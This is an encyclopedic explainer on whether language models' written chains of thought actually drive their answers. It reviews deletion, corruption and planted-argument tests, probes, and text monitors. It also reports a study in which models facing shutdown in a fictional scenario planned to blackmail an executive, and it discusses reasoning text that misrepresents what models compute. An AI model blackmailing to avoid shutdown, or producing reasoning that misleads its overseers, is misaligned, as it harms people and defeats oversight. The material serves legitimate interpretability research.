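# Pseudo-explanations in language model reasoning: text with no causal link to the solution

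## What it means for written reasoning to be disconnected from the answer

A pseudo-explanation is text that a language model presents as the reasoning behind an answer, but whose content neither contributed to the answer nor describes how the model reached it. Such text can be fluent and even correct. The problem arises because most current models write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text before the final answer, and readers often take it for a record of how the model worked. The practice dates from 2022, when researchers noticed that models made fewer mistakes on simple logic and mathematics problems when prompted to "think step by step". Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write this text unprompted. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell summarizes what is known: the method improves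 results, the text does not necessarily match what happens inside the model, and much of the text can be removed without loss.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises experiments in which the company's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, to add 36 and 59. The model answered 95. When asked how it got there, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The researchers found that the model had instead used two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out only the last digit.

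In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of the model out of parts called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features fed into which. On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed into a feature for sums near 92. On the precise path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 fed into a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

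Part of the model's account is close to what the researchers found, since looking up the last digit of 6 + 9 resembles the first step of the schoolbook method. They did not find the carried 1, but their tracing captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so it may still carry in a part they did not see. They also tested whether the lookup feature affects the model's output, using a journal citation whose year depends on the same last-digit sum. When they swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Anthropic suggests that the explanation and the computation differ because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without any such guide.

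### How a model generates text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces them one at a time. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as a loop. Call the user's input $S_0$ and the model $M$. In each cycle the model takes the whole sequence so far and outputs one token, which joins the end of the sequence:

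$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "append". The same loop produces the chain of thought and then the final answer.

Earlier tokens influence later ones because they are part of the input to every later cycle. Within a cycle, attention layers move information between token positions, and other layers process it at each position. If a model working on a problem about a dance class has written that 4 of the 20 students take contemporary dance, a later cycle can retrieve the 4 and subtract it. Only the tokens carry information from one cycle to the next. Models also cache intermediate values to save time, but they could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens.

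Levy and colleagues compare a model writing out its reasoning to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down results worth keeping, do plenty of work between words without recording it, and might use private abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

Much of the model's work goes unrecorded, because each cycle passes through the whole network but produces only one token. Lindsey and colleagues found a reasoning step that changed the output without appearing in the text. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it wrote "Austin". Features for Texas were active even though the word "Texas" appeared nowhere, and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model wrote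 "Sacramento" instead.

Text can also drive an answer without explaining it. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems in which each number depends on all those before it:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\,C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1$$

A program that computes the Catalan numbers one per cycle and appends each to a list will write 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. It needs all five earlier numbers to compute 42, which is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. But the list doesn't explain 42, because it omits the products and the sum, and a different procedure could have produced the same list.

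In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues also argue from the design of transformers, the networks behind these models. A transformer works towards an answer in several ways at once, while a text can only set out one thing after another. For 24 ÷ 3, a model might simultaneously recall the fact, recognise the 8 times table and compute the division. A written account of long division would then cover at most one of these processes. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for this comes from smaller models and may not transfer perfectly to larger ones.

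### Three kinds of text

People use "the model's reasoning" to refer to three different texts. One is the raw chain of thought, the tokens the model generates before its answer. Each token becomes part of the input for generating every later token, so the chain of thought can affect the answer, but it may not.

Users often don't see the raw chain of thought. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that the thinking text they receive is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought", and that many of its models omit even the summary by default. According to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, the system returns only the final output unless the developer turns on "thought summaries". OpenAI has not published raw chains of thought since 2024, according to Quanta Magazine. In May 2026, one of its models solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics.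 The company then released a summary of the chain of thought that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. The summary may not reflect the chain of thought, or the chain of thought may not reflect the computation, and an outsider who finds a fault in the summary cannot tell which has happened.

The remaining kind is an explanation that the user requests after the answer, like the account of carrying the 1. It cannot have contributed to an answer that already existed. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that it cannot describe the answer's origin either. The model produces the explanation in another run, by predicting a likely continuation of the request, without inspecting the weights and activations that produced the original output. He calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed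 to explain. He thinks the same holds when a single prompt asks for both an answer and an explanation.

Sarkar's conclusion assumes that the model has no access to information about its earlier processing, which is open to question. As Levy and colleagues point out, the model rebuilds the same internal states from the same tokens in every cycle, and attention can carry information forward from them. A later explanation could therefore draw on the states that led to the answer. The addition example shows that a model can fail to do this, but it doesn't show that no model could. Sarkar's practical warning holds either way. He recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had confidently confirmed that it was. Sarkar thinks such explanations can still be useful as arguments for the user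 to weigh, provided that nobody presents them as an account of the model.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. The account of carrying the 1 is highly plausible but largely unfaithful.

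Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures only plausibility, since raters who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system decided. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that demand for user-friendly products also creates commercial pressure for plausible text that reads well.

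Written reasoning can be wrong and still be faithful to how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, miscalculates the hypotenuse as 16, adds the three sides and answers 33. If it did use the 16, the text faithfully records the mistake, and a reader can find it there. Barez and colleagues describe the opposite situation, in which a model writes 16, later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" without comment, and gives the correct answer of 30. A reader who followed the written steps would not arrive at that answer.

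Definitions differ on whether faithful reasoning must also be correct. Barez and colleagues require it to be procedurally correct, so under their definition the answer of 33 could never come with a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg want to be able to interpret wrong predictions just as well as right ones, so they leave correctness out of their definition. Their definition is more useful for finding out whether the text is disconnected from the answer, because a test that also penalizes errors confuses incorrect reasoning with disconnected reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a strict standard would fail all of them.

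### Four ways text can relate to an answer

Written reasoning can play the role it appears to play in reaching the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to work out the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the square root of 64 active at the step where the text gave that calculation. When they put different suggested answers in the prompt, the model still computed 8 each time.

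Written text can help a model reach an answer even when the text's meaning plays no part. Levy and colleagues imagine a version of the Catalan program that adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. Its output would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program would work perfectly, but a reader who took the numbers literally would misunderstand all of them. There are real cases too. Some models, for example, do better on certain tasks after writing only rows of dots. Such text is useful to the model, but it is still a pseudo-explanation if someone presents it as the reasoning.

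A model may not use the reasoning it writes. It may have settled on the answer before it starts writing, or compute the answer in some other way. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call this post-hoc reasoning and note that reasoning can appear before an answer without causing it. Unused text is usually a pseudo-explanation, but it can happen to describe the process correctly. For example, if Claude 3.5 Haiku had replied that it combined a rough estimate with a separately computed last digit, the reply would have been faithful even though it came too late to affect the answer.

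**Some text misreports what the model did.** The account of carrying the 1 is a pseudo-explanation of this kind, and the same study contains another. When the model needed the cosine of 23423, which it could not readily compute, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no trace of a calculation, though their method may have missed one.

In a variant, the prompt included a user's claim to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The next step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the model worked backwards from the 4 to write 0.8 for the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its written steps to reach the new one. This text is unfaithful because the model presented a number derived from the hint as the result of a calculation. But if the written 0.8 then helped produce the final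 4, the content of the text contributed to the answer, so the text is not a pseudo-explanation in the strict sense. Different lines in one chain of thought can relate to the answer in different ways.

### Why reading the text cannot settle the matter

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not, by itself, an explanation of the model's behaviour. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated the chains as a way to interpret a model. They also distinguish causal text from faithful text. A written step is causal if changing it changes the answer. Text with causal steps may still be unfaithful because it leaves out other influences, such as a hint in the prompt.

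A plausible argument for a correct answer can be useful whatever its origin. A doctor can check a diagnosis against textbook reasoning even if the model got it by matching similar cases, but this doesn't help the doctor predict when the matching will fail. Researchers disagree about whether the text usually means what it appears to mean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would", while Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compared the text to mumbling to jog one's memory. Levy and colleagues leave the question open, but allow that training on so much human writing may incline models to use words in line with their ordinary meaning. Lanham and colleagues found that reliance on the written steps varied widely from task to task. A general verdict either way would therefore be wrong for many individual texts.

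Even a careful reader cannot tell from the text alone whether written reasoning is connected to the answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with 80 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They read reasoning on grade-school mathematics problems from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, two models whose raw chains of thought are public. The researchers removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later one, with random sampling switched off. If the new sentence differed in meaning, the later sentence depended on the removed one. Participants then had to pick the influential sentence out of four.

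Participants were right 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and nobody reached 50%. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed, the majority choice was right only 40% of the time. In one problem about a man running sprints, removing the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," which looks like filler, stopped the model from going on to state that each sprint is 60 metres. The sentence that set out the facts of the problem did not have this influence on the text.

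The experiment is narrow in scope because it measured what made a model write a particular next sentence, not what made it give its answer, and because both models could solve these problems easily. Still, it shows that a sentence's apparent importance is a poor guide to its influence. Training produces fluent text whether or not the model uses it, so fluency is not evidence either way.

A test of whether written reasoning affects the answer has to either change something, such as the question or the written steps, and observe the answer, or examine the model's internal workings. Barez and colleagues warn that an edited chain of thought may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the answer could change because the text is odd rather than because the step mattered. Examining the model's internal workings is laborious and gives an incomplete picture. Lindsey and colleagues got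 satisfying insight from their tracing on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

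## Deleting and altering steps to see whether the answer changes

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues designed tests that change a model's written reasoning and make it answer again. Most later methods adapt these tests. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks, ranging from school science to algebra. For each question, they collected 100 chains of thought, averaging four sentences each.

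To look for post-hoc reasoning, researchers cut each chain after every sentence in turn and made the model answer from what remained, a method called forced answering. They also had another model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. One algebra question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. This answer depended on the written step. When the rewritten sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

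For each task, the researchers plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how far into the chain the cut or mistake came. The score is the area above this curve, so 0 means that the answer never changed. Algebra word problems scored 0.44 for cuts and 0.52 for mistakes, while easy science questions scored 0.02 and 0.07. The model got 96% of those science questions right with or without a chain, so it had little need for one. Across tasks, though, the model's reliance on the chain was only loosely related to how much the chain improved accuracy. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet these questions had the second-highest scores.

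Lanham and colleagues also checked whether the text might help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Replacing the chain with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, so extra processing alone did not help this model. Accuracy barely changed when another model paraphrased the chain, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in its wording.

Larger models relied less on the text. On seven of the eight tasks, a chain of thought changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, reliance fell as the models got bigger and as the sums got easier. The researchers acknowledged that they could not check their tests against the model's actual reasoning, because they had no independent way of knowing how it reached its answers.

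Counting changed answers misses smaller effects, such as a model becoming less sure of an answer that it still gives. Later researchers therefore often measure the probability of the answer, as *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) does for several of these tests. *LIFT* (2025) writes the test of cutting the chain before step $i$ as a drop in log-probability:

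$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer and $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the steps. A large drop means the answer depends on something in step $i$ or a later one, but does not identify which step.

### The True Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measure the effect of one step at a time, treating each sentence as a step. To alter a step, they raise or lower the numbers in it by 1, 2 or 3, or delete it if it has no numbers. They then cut the chain off after that step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability that the model assigns to the answer it gave after the full chain, whether or not that answer was correct.

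They repeat the comparison after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps, which shows whether the step can lead to the answer without their support. Let $C$ be the earlier steps, $s$ the step under test and $y^*$ the original answer, and let a prime mark an altered version. Leaving out the question, which is always present, the two effects are:

$$E_{\text{nec}} = P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')$$

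$$E_{\text{suf}} = P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')$$

The first effect measures the step's necessity and the second its sufficiency. The True Thinking Score is half the sum of their sizes:

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|E_{\text{nec}}| + |E_{\text{suf}}|\right)$$

The formula ignores the signs, so a step that pushes the model away from its answer can score as highly as one that supports it. The following table illustrates the score with invented numbers.

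| Invented example | Earlier steps intact: step original / altered | Earlier steps altered: step original / altered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decorative step | 0.970 / 0.966 | 0.300 / 0.296 | 0.004 |
| Redundant step | 0.970 / 0.968 | 0.850 / 0.300 | 0.276 |

Altering the decorative step lowers the model's confidence by 0.004 whether the earlier steps are intact or altered, so its score is 0.004. Zhao and colleagues count a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. The redundant step might repeat a total that the model has already worked out. Altering it makes almost no difference while the earlier total is intact, but a large difference once the earlier total is wrong. The step is sufficient but not necessary for the answer, and a test that left the earlier steps alone would have missed its effect.

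On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Zhao and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. The decorative steps were mostly calculations and were scattered among influential ones. In one chain, after finding that the side of an octagon was about 4.14 inches, a model wrote that it would compute this "more accurately" and worked through the decimals to reach 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

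Two further experiments suggest that the score reflects a real difference between steps. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The researchers also took the average difference between a model's internal activations on high-scoring and zero-scoring steps, and added it to the activations for an altered step that had not affected the model's correct answer. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this made the answer wrong in 55% of cases on one set of competition problems, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. The effect was weaker in a Llama model, at about 18%.

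The score can miss steps that matter because they shape what the model writes next, since the model must answer immediately after the step under test. Some of the low-scoring sentences that Zhao and colleagues print discuss how to split a quadrilateral into two triangles, and the model then calculates the area of each. Choosing a method like this could determine the rest of a solution without raising the model's confidence in a final number it has yet to calculate. The researchers acknowledge that their method may miss some causal pathways.

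### Deleting sentences from commercial models

Most companies do not let outsiders read the probabilities that the True Thinking Score requires. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, use only the model's answers, so they can test commercial models through an API. They ask a model to think step by step, and they split its response into sentences. They then delete one sentence at a time, asking for the answer again each time. Next, they give the model each sentence on its own. The question stays in the prompt throughout.

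Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that lead to the original answer on their own. The score combines them:

$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

The initials stand for Step-Level Reasoning Capacity. Suppose a response has six sentences. Deleting either of two of them changes the answer, and one sentence alone recovers it. The score is then 2/6 × 5/6, or about 0.28. Sufficiency lowers this score but raises the True Thinking Score. Basu and Chakraborty are looking for chains in which the model needs every step, so the redundant step in the table above would lower a model's score.

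They tested 16 models on up to six tasks. The table gives results for eight of the models on judging whether film reviews are positive or negative and on solving grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset.

| Model | Reviews: necessity / sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity / sufficiency | Mathematics: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% / 98.2% | 8.8% / 80.3% | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% / 91.4% | 4.8% / 88.7% | 0.005 |
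| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% / 96.7% | 3.6% / 93.4% | 0.002 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% / 79.5% | 1.4% / 90.9% | 0.001 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% / 60.7% | 28.4% / 70.5% | 0.084 |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4% / 96.8% | 15.7% / 83.1% | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% / 44.3% | 91.3% / 5.7% | 0.861 |
| o4-mini | 88.3% / 1.6% | 87.5% / 1.7% | 0.860 |

Low necessity can mean that the model doesn't need a chain at all, or that it needs one but can spare any single sentence. To separate these cases, Basu and Chakraborty also measured accuracy when the model had to give its answer directly. They call the reasoning genuine if the chain raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points and necessity is above 20%. If the chain helps that much but necessity is 20% or lower, they call it scaffolding. If the chain adds 20 points or less and necessity is 20% or lower, they call it decoration. Of the 22 model-task combinations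 they classified, seven were genuine, six were scaffolding and nine were decoration.

Kimi-K2.5 on mathematics is their most extreme case of scaffolding. It solved 2% of the problems when it answered directly and 96% when it wrote a chain of thought, yet deleting a sentence from the chain changed its answer only about 1% of the time. A user could trust such a model's answers more because it wrote a chain, but couldn't treat any particular sentence as the reason for them.

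The size of the gain is doubtful, however. Kimi-K2.5 also scored 3% on film reviews when answering directly, where guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%. Basu and Chakraborty tried three wordings of the direct prompt, got 0% each time, and concluded that the model cannot answer without its steps. A score so far below guessing more probably means that the model's output often contained no answer their program could read. If this also happened on mathematics, the true gain is smaller than 94 points, and the evidence that the steps are scaffolding rather than decoration is weaker.

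### Corrupted steps and planted arguments

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt one step, delete everything after it and measure how much the model's preference for the correct answer weakens. They work with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. The margin $LD$ is the logit of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival, divided by the typical spread of the model's logits so that different models are comparable. Their measure, Normalized Logit Difference Decay, is the percentage of this margin that the corruption removes:

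$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, for example, the result is 75. A negative result means the model became more confident in the correct answer after the corruption.

Ye and colleagues tested three models with between 6.7 and 9 billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics, the average was about 96 for versions of Llama and DeepSeek and 61.5 for Gemma. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, Llama averaged 20.6 and DeepSeek 84.3, but Gemma averaged −52.5 while answering 99% of the puzzles correctly. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemma's answers did not depend on its reasoning. But a shift of that size means the text did affect Gemma, so the result shows only that Gemma did not need the correct steps.

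They also report a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through a chain, after which further steps add little. But in their individual results, the peak effect falls anywhere from five-eighths of the way through to the last step. They acknowledge that, because they delete everything after the corrupted step, a weak effect may also mean that the steps before it were already enough.

A planted argument tests the response to a whole line of reasoning. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, place a plausible but wrong argument at the start of a model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. The benchmark has 7,186 items covering mathematics, code, law and four other areas. They use an item only if the planted argument contradicts the position that the model took without it. To count as faithful, the model must meet three conditions:

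- Its original reasoning and answer agree.
- After the planted argument, it either stays with that argument's position or identifies what was wrong before departing from it.
- The planted argument changes the position of its reasoning or its answer.

Twelve open models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because they were inconsistent after the planted argument. A model might continue from the wrong argument and then give the right answer without mentioning the change, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction. Only 24% of outputs on code and 28% on mathematics were faithful, compared with 70% on legal questions. Under the third condition, even a careful model that openly points out the planted error and returns to its original position fails, because neither its position nor its answer has changed. Failures of this condition were less common than inconsistency.

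### Why an unchanged answer does not prove that the text was unused

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more, and the researchers change the model's written step to say that she buys 7 more and has 12. The model may continue with 12, ignore the change and answer 8, or object that the problem says 3 and recalculate 8. Because the last two responses give the same final answer, a test that checks only that answer cannot distinguish them, even though the model must take the altered step into account to correct it.

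The model can correct for a deleted or altered step because it still has the question, and if the question is easy, it can solve it again from scratch. This explains how almost any sentence from GPT-5.4's reasoning could be "sufficient" for judging a film review, since the prompt also included the review. It also means that these tests show what a model can do without a step, and the model may have used the step when it was there even if removing it doesn't change the answer. This is less of a concern on problems that the model cannot solve without writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, who found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

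Repetition can also hide a step's influence. If a chain states a total twice, the model can still read one statement when the other is deleted. Basu and Chakraborty try to rule this out for GPT-5.4. They reason that if a model has $k$ separate routes to the answer, necessity can be at most $1/k$, so a necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But that bound implies at most 1,000 routes, and there could be as few as two. With two complete routes, deleting a sentence from one leaves the other intact, so necessity could be zero. The True Thinking Score handles repetition better by altering the earlier steps, but it changes only their numbers, so facts repeated in words remain.

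A deleted idea may also come back if the model goes on writing. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studied four models in a fictional scenario where the model faces shutdown and can blackmail an executive to prevent it. The researchers removed a sentence, had the model write the rest of its reasoning 100 times, and compared the resulting decisions. By this measure, different types of sentence seemed about equally important. When the researchers looked only at chains where the sentence's meaning never reappeared, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out, while declarations such as "My primary goal is survival" had almost no effect on the decision. Deleting a plan only once had understated its influence because the models kept writing it again.

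Barez and colleagues warned that odd-looking text might change an answer for the wrong reason. Such text can also leave the answer unchanged even when the reasoning affects it. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the blackmail reasoning. When they wrote the sentences by hand, 24.5% had no visible effect on the text that followed, and the rate of blackmail hardly changed. When they used sentences that the model itself had generated at that point, only 11.4% had no visible effect, and in some cases blackmail stopped entirely. A researcher who had used only handwritten edits might have concluded that the reasoning had no effect on the model's decision.

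Tests through an API face another obstacle when the company hides the raw chain of thought. The tester may then be deleting sentences from the visible explanation instead of the hidden reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty paste the remaining sentences into a new prompt, where the model may treat them as a user's notes and do new hidden reasoning before it answers. Han and colleagues had this problem with closed models, which frequently treated their planted arguments as user input. They based their main results on open models.

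A changed answer doesn't show that the model used the meaning of the text, so *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) combines several tests. If a model settles on its answer before writing, removing the chain of thought should make little difference. If it hides information in its wording, it will need the chain, but paraphrasing the chain should remove the benefit. If it reasons internally while it writes, it will also seem to need the chain, but unrelated filler should work just as well.

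### The disagreement over reinforcement learning

Many reasoning models have been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some standard, such as a correct final answer. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that this training is the strongest predictor of whether a model depends on its steps. They cite the high necessity of o4-mini and of two models based on DeepSeek-R1. But when Zhao and colleagues tested a model based on DeepSeek-R1 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, the average step scored about 0.03, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3.

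Part of the gap comes from differences in the problems and the scores. Competition problems lead these models to write very long chains with many repeated checks, so a typical sentence matters less than it would in a short solution to a school problem. The two scores also measure different effects. Altering a step might lower the model's confidence from 0.97 to 0.90, which is enough for the step not to count as decorative but not enough to change the answer. Under the deletion test, Kimi-K2.5 needed about 1% of its sentences on school mathematics. Under the True Thinking Score, about 65% of Kimi-K2.6's steps on competition problems had more than a negligible effect. The model versions and problems differ, but the two results would be compatible even if they came from a single model.

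The case for reinforcement learning also has weaknesses. The DeepSeek models in both studies are distilled versions, smaller models trained to imitate text written by DeepSeek-R1, so high necessity in these models may come from imitation. Basu and Chakraborty count Grok-4's reasoning mode as evidence that writing extra reasoning without reinforcement learning is not enough. But its developer, xAI, has not said how it trained that mode. Their argument is circular because they classified the mode by its low necessity in their tests, which is the result that the classification is supposed to explain.

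The results for o4-mini on film reviews are hard to believe. Given the review and one sentence of reasoning, the model repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, whereas random guessing would match it about 50% of the time. Deleting a single sentence supposedly reversed its answer in 88% of cases. Both figures would make sense if the model often returned no readable answer and the program counted this as a change. The program had already misread Claude Opus's responses on a news classification task in the same study, putting the model's necessity at 73%. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program, the figure was 3.5%.

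Han and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison by testing versions of the same model at different stages of training. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, lowered the share of faithful outputs from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Both models are small, and the benchmark measures whether a model responds coherently to a planted argument, not whether its answer depends on each of its own steps. Still, the result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning reliably makes a model's answers depend on its reasoning. A direct test would apply a step-level score to one model before and after that training. Basu and Chakraborty leave comparing their score with the True Thinking Score on the same models to future work.

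## Finding the answer inside the model before the reasoning ends

Deleting or altering a step in the chain of thought shows whether the text can change the answer, but not when the model reached it. To find out when, researchers leave the chain of thought unchanged and look for the answer inside the model at many points along the way. If the model has already reached its final answer a tenth of the way through, the remaining text cannot have produced that answer, although it may have served to check it.

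### Probes, forced answering and monitors

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the network computes at each token. To train one, researchers run the model on many questions, save the activations and label them with the answer the model eventually gave. They use that answer even when it is wrong, because the probe is meant to predict the model's answer. The probe learns which activation patterns go with which answer, and the researchers then test it on new questions.

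Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, build a very simple probe for yes-or-no questions. They take the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts and average them separately for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

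The more closely the activations for a new question line up with $w$, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes".

A single token in the middle of a long reasoning chain rarely holds enough information to predict the final answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an attention probe, which takes in all the tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each. The probe is trained on chains cut at random points so that it works at any length. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, reports in its summary of the paper that the probe predicted the final answer to four-option questions with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the chain. Single-token probes reached at most 32%, compared with 25% for guessing.

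Forced answering cuts off the reasoning and prompts the model itself for an answer, instead of using a separate classifier (a probe). This prompt passes through all the model's layers, so the model may work out something it had not worked out before the cut. A probe has far less capacity to do that.

A monitor is a second language model that reads only the text. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor and let it reply "N/A" when the chain so far did not indicate an answer, to discourage it from solving the question itself. They call the gap between the monitor's accuracy and the accuracy of the probe or forced answering "performativity". A large gap means the model could already give its final answer while its text still read as if the question were undecided. Goodfire stresses that the term does not imply deception.

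### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues compared the three methods on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), using two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that take several steps to solve. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the chain, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

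The researchers measured this by comparing how steeply the accuracy curves rise, averaging the difference over the chain. Suppose the probe's accuracy climbs steadily from 80% to 100% over a chain while the monitor's climbs from 30% to 100%. With the chain's full length set to 1, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.7, and the difference is 0.5.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
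|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is large for DeepSeek-R1 but much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose score on the hard questions is still about half its score on the easy ones. A score near 0 means that the gap between the probe and the monitor stays about the same size, not that they agree.

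One MMLU-Redux question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was more than 90% confident in option B as soon as DeepSeek-R1 had processed the question. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, probes predicted the answers to the same MMLU-Redux questions less accurately at the start of the chain. This fits the contrast between the two question sets, because the same question is harder for a smaller model.

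Boppana and colleagues also asked whether phrases such as "wait" reflect real doubt. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence started at 90% or above and never dropped below 90%. About 2% of the steps in these responses were reconsiderations, sudden realisations or backtracking, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. The paper's abstract says such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but a rate only about twice as high does not support that wording. The steps also did not reliably occur near a shift. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often just after the probe's reading shifted, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the backtracking tended to come before the shift. Backtracking is therefore a sign that the model was uncertain at some point in the response, but it does not reliably show when its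 belief shifted.

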